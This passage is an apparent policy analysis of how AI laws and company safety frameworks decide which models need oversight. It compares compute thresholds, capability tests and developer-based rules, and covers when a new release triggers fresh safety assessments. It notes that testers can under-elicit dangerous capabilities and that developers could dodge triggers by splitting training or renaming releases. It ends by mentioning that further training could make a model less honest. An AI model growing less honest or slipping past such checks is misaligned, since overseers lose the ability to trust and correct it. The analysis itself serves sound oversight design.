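Actual models show the same erosion. Kimi K2.5 is probably below the EU's threshold, yet it scores 22 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4, which is probably above it. The compute rule alone would probably not cover Kimi K2.5, though the Commission could still designate it.

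Whether lawmakers should lower the threshold as methods improve depends on what it is for, as Erben and colleagues point out. It has to fall if it is meant to cover every model with a certain level of capability, but rise if it is meant to cover only the few largest models of the day.

EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If efficiency has tripled each year since then, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to stay at the same level of capability. If the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year, it would have to rise to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to stay at the same fraction of their compute. After three years, these two thresholds would differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

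The lower threshold would be nearly unworkable. The Commission's guidelines mention a model with only 1.7 billion parameters that took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Regulators would have to examine very many models of that size, and few would match the best models of 2023, because an average efficiency rate does not apply to every model.

A capability may also become less dangerous over time. Erben and colleagues note that society can adapt to a risk, for example by using other AI models to defend against it. This is a reason to stop applying the strictest rules to older capabilities, but it is less convincing for those that remain dangerous however common they become, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

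### Three criticisms and the usual reply

In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter argue that regulators can't deal with efficiency just by updating the number in a compute threshold, because developers now use compute in so many different ways.

The most serious criticism of a compute threshold is that some training adds much more capability per operation than other training. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks this improvement added less than 10% to the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. A developer could make the same kind of improvement to a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and still stay below a threshold of 10^25.

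Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that compute thresholds would become useless if developers kept improving the same base model with post-training that used little compute, but that they saw no sign of this. There are clear signs now, since OpenAI made large gains from o1 to GPT-5, reportedly without replacing GPT-4o's base model. However, the gains eventually took more compute, so thresholds are much less accurate but not useless.

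Epoch AI's second criticism is that some important uses of compute don't appear in the total. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining. The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but the US executive order did not. Neither counted the training of reward models, although OpenAI's researchers credited a strong reward model with much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

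The third criticism is that a training compute threshold, however carefully lawmakers define the total, can't account for what a model gains after training. A model can do more when a product gives it tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code. Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model a much better programmer without further training.

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these points but reply that compute only has to identify which models deserve a closer look, and that regulators can then examine what those models can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Epoch AI largely agrees, because developers decide before training roughly how much compute to use, and auditors can check the amount later.

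This answer works well when the filter catches too many models, because a developer can show that its model is harmless and regulators lose only some time. It is weaker when the filter misses a dangerous model, because that model might get no review at all. Anthropic's recent models are some evidence against Epoch AI's expectation that the most advanced capabilities would keep appearing in the models with the most compute.

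The reply therefore works better for the EU than for California and New York. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the states', and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. On Anthropic's figures, most of its 2026 models would fall below the states' threshold, although the two laws could still cover the company if it has trained any larger model.

### Comparing the repairs

The table applies four kinds of rule to eight models to show how much the choice of rule matters. It uses Epoch AI's central estimates of training compute and its ECI scores. The relative threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, Grok 4's. The capability rule covers models that score at least 145 on the ECI, a level chosen only for illustration.

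| Model | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above the relative threshold | ECI of 145 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grok 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | No | No | Yes |

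The 10^26 threshold and the capability rule each cover three models, but Grok 4 is the only one covered by both. The 10^25 threshold covers two of the three most capable models, but also five weaker ones.

Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and regulators have limited staff. The change would also match the threshold in the two state laws. However, the EU would probably lose automatic coverage of GPT-5 while keeping it for GPT-4.5. The proposal made more sense in early 2025, when the most capable models were more likely to be the largest.

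Erben and colleagues want regulators to review any compute threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it covers, how capable those models are and how fast efficiency is improving. If the compute used in training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold set for six months has to allow for about a doubling. Frequent changes make planning harder for developers, who may be in the middle of a training run when the threshold changes. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing the range they expect for future thresholds.

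**A relative threshold.** Erben and colleagues also list a threshold set relative to the largest training run. Its main advantage, as Kumar and Manning's forecast shows, is that it would keep the regulator's workload steady. But it depends on knowing the size of the largest run. For example, if the threshold is one-tenth of the largest run and a company has secretly trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold should be 5 × 10^26 FLOP, even if public information suggests 5 × 10^25. A company could also announce a huge run to exempt its competitors' models or its own smaller ones. A relative threshold is therefore practical only if developers have to report their compute confidentially to a regulator. Even then, it would miss efficient models such as Kimi K2.5.

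**Capability tests.** Sexton favors a capability-based definition that experts can update, ideally in federal law. Epoch AI suggests combining compute with benchmarks and tests by experts. Testing capability is the most direct approach, since capability is much closer than compute to what worries lawmakers. However, regulators can run the tests only after much of the training is finished, and they need skilled staff and new tests as the old ones become too easy. The law would also have to specify how much inference compute each test allows.

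Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations instead of individual models. A law could cover every company whose revenue or spending on AI research exceeds a set amount. California's SB 53 partly does this already by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These figures are in company accounts, and nobody has to decide which experiments or teacher models belong to which release. Such a law can also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells.

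A rule that covers developers according to their spending can miss a small company with an efficient model. Magic trained its strong base model for about $4 million, far below any spending limit meant for the largest companies. Such a rule might also burden a large company's harmless models unless it reserves the strictest duties for the strongest ones. Sacks could still prefer this approach to a compute threshold, since he wanted Anthropic's bill limited to companies truly at the frontier.

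Epoch AI and Sexton also support rules for particular applications, which would cover the tools and products built around a model. Such rules suit harms such as fraud or discrimination, where the danger depends on how people use the system. They come too late for a model that is dangerous before release, for example because someone could steal it.

The best option is probably to keep a compute threshold near 10^25 FLOP as an early warning, add a rule for large developers, and use capability tests to decide which models get the strictest duties. The EU already has most of this, but to use its designation power, regulators must find capable models whose developers had no duty to notify them. Asking smaller developers for a short report when a model passes a set benchmark score would help regulators find these models with little extra work.

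## Deciding when a new version counts as a new model

Developers keep changing a model even after it has crossed the threshold that brings it under a law. OpenAI released seven numbered versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in eleven months, and reportedly built several of them on one base model. Anthropic once replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a better model and kept the name. Regulators and company safety teams have to decide which releases need new safety tests. Testing every release thoroughly would use up scarce staff time, but if they rely on old results, they could miss a dangerous new ability.

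### The European one-third test

In the EU, whether a new version counts as a new model depends on who makes the changes. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything the original developer does from the start of the main pretraining run as part of one model's "lifecycle". The law firm Orrick, in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), concludes that later training by the original developer never creates a new model.

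The developer's duties last as long as the model does. It must keep the documentation up to date, keep a running total of training compute and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's higher threshold, and later adds post-training equal to 20% of that. Even if the new version has a different name, the total is now 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer must notify the Commission.

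Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the lifecycle rule could extend that deadline to some newer models. If GPT-5 uses GPT-4o's base model, as SemiAnalysis reported, OpenAI could argue that the two are legally one model and claim the 2027 deadline for both. The Commission might well reject this argument, but it follows fairly directly from the Commission's own definition.

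Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model, with legal duties of its own, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. It chose a fraction because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number of operations would treat small and large models unequally.

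A third of the training compute for the Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on R1's answers would be about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 500 times the estimated compute for that extra training. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach this threshold today and expects more to do so as companies spend more on them. If another company pretrained the base model for Cursor's Composer 1.5, Cursor may already have reached it, because post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model.

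A company that meets the test usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties that apply to such models and must notify the Commission.

If the second company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. For an original model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, this is a twentieth of the normal limit. The second company's duties could therefore depend on whether the first company shares its training compute figure.

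Developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market. They then run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose and justify. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, inference compute, the stage of development, or the users and tools the model has access to. If the results are worrying, the developer must widen the assessment or repeat it in full. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that the full process also applies before a significant update.

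### California's undefined phrase

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a transparency report whenever a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers, which the law defines by revenue, must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can meet the requirement by publishing this information in a system card.

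The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to publish their own definition and follow it. This lets definitions change with the technology and lets outsiders compare them, but it also lets a company choose a lenient one. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but don't have to publish a definition.

California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of "frontier model" and the two kinds of developer every year, starting by January 2027. The required review doesn't cover the term "substantially modified". The reporting duty applies only when a developer makes a model available to others. For models used internally, large developers send the state a summary of any risk assessments, normally every three months.

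### From compute multiples to capability

The first company safety frameworks mostly tied new tests to effective compute. In 2023, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase, including during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to test at every doubling during training. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi welcomed this as stricter than Anthropic's interval. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the compute triggers alone, a hundredfold increase in effective compute would mean six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

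In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but stopped counting post-training towards it, and instead set a separate limit of six months of accumulated post-training. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

Under the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), Anthropic no longer uses a compute multiple to decide when to report on risk. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, independently of individual releases. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already publicly analysed. If a model used only inside the company significantly increases certain risks, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis.

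OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU's Code. For models under EU law, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example the framework gives is further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities. Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. OpenAI can choose whether to run lighter tests on an updated release.

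METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including Google DeepMind's. These thresholds usually determine what protection a model needs once it can do something dangerous. A company still needs a rule for when to check whether a model has reached a threshold.

### One release under every rule

Suppose a developer trains its best model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and releases it as version 5.2. Over the next four months, it uses another 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20% of the original compute, on more reinforcement learning for the same base model and releases the result as version 5.3. The new version scores 12 points higher on the ECI, about the same as the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

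| Rule | Does the release trigger it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU, change by the original developer | Yes, for a new risk assessment | Legally the same model, but the old assessment is probably out of date |
| EU, same change by another company that knows the original compute | No | 20% is less than a third |
| EU, same change by another company that can't estimate the original compute | Yes | 4 × 10^25 FLOP is above the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^24 |
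| SB 53 | Probably | Depends on the developer's definition of "substantially modified" |
| Early multiples of 2, 4 and 6 | No, if they count only raw compute | The total grew 1.2 times |
| Early three-month limits | Yes | Four months have passed |
| Anthropic's 2024 six-month limit | Not yet | Two months remain |
| Anthropic's current policy | Yes | The model is significantly more capable |
| OpenAI's current framework | Yes, for a model under EU law | Post-training materially changed its capabilities |

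The early multiples were based on effective compute, so their result is less certain. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training could replace about nine tenths of a model's pretraining. If this developer's reinforcement learning worked as well, effective compute would have risen about tenfold, enough to trigger all three multiples. Anthropic's 2024 rule excluded post-training from the multiple, so the increase under that rule would be zero.

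The result also depends on how much compute was used to train the original model. If the developer had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, both versions would be below California's threshold and SB 53 would not require a report. If the developer had used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the extra training would bring the total to 1.08 × 10^26, and the law would cover the model for the first time.

The one-third compute threshold's most worrying failure is missing a significant change by another company that knows how much compute the original model used. The Commission could still decide that the company had created a new model, because the test is whether the model changed significantly and the one-third figure is only a guide. But a company that checked only its compute could reasonably think it had no new duties. DeepSeek needed only about 6% of V3's training compute to turn it into the reasoning model R1, so another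 company could have made a similar change and stayed far below one-third.

### Choosing a trigger

A compute trigger gives the earliest warning, but it misses large gains from small amounts of training, and companies could avoid it by splitting up the work. If regulators judged each modification separately, three companies could in turn each increase a model's training compute by 30% without passing the one-third test. The final model would have 2.2 times the original compute. Lowering the limit to 5% would catch both the example release and a change like R1, but also more routine fine-tuning.

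A rule based on version numbers is the easiest to avoid, because a developer can easily release a new model under an old name. It would also have required new tests of GPT-5.1, which scored no higher than GPT-5.

**Elapsed time.** A time limit is the hardest trigger to avoid because developers can't control when it comes due. But capabilities can improve too much before the next test. At the recent pace, the best ECI score rises by about 7 points in six months. A time limit therefore works well as a backstop but is too slow to be the only rule.

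A trigger based on measured capability would cover the example release regardless of who made the change. Anthropic (2026) also suggests that lawmakers may eventually want a capability threshold.

A developer has to run some tests on a new version to find out whether it needs a full assessment. The Code's lighter tests are a sensible way to do this, since a developer could run a short automated set on every changed version and reserve the full assessment for those that improve.

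Testers can also underestimate a model. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's staff acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in earlier tests, meaning testers had not brought out everything the models could do. The commenter added that this posed little risk because the models were far below the danger thresholds. Later models will not always have that margin. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is the right approach, especially when testers have given the model few tokens or tools.

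A company can avoid a capability trigger by interpreting it loosely. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* criticises one of OpenAI's triggers for relying on a "generational improvement" without defining it or giving a way to compare releases. Anthropic's "significantly more capable" has a similar problem because Anthropic decides what counts as significant. An outside evaluator could decide instead, or the company could publish a numerical threshold in advance.

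The number should measure the gain since the last full assessment, because small improvements can add up. Suppose a company fully assesses GPT-5 and does so again only after a gain of 5 ECI points, which is about four months of progress at the frontier. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, no release in the September ECI scores beat the one before it by more than 3.7 points. Comparing each release with the previous one would never trigger a new assessment, despite a total gain of 11 points. Comparing each release with the last fully assessed model would trigger one at GPT-5.4, which scored 6.5 points above GPT-5. If the company also had to reassess at least every six months, it would have reassessed GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and then GPT-5.5 in April.

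The ECI is convenient for this illustration, but a safety team should set separate limits for abilities such as hacking, which could improve sharply while the overall score barely changes. The short tests should also cover behaviour, because further training could make a model less honest or easier to misuse without making it more capable.
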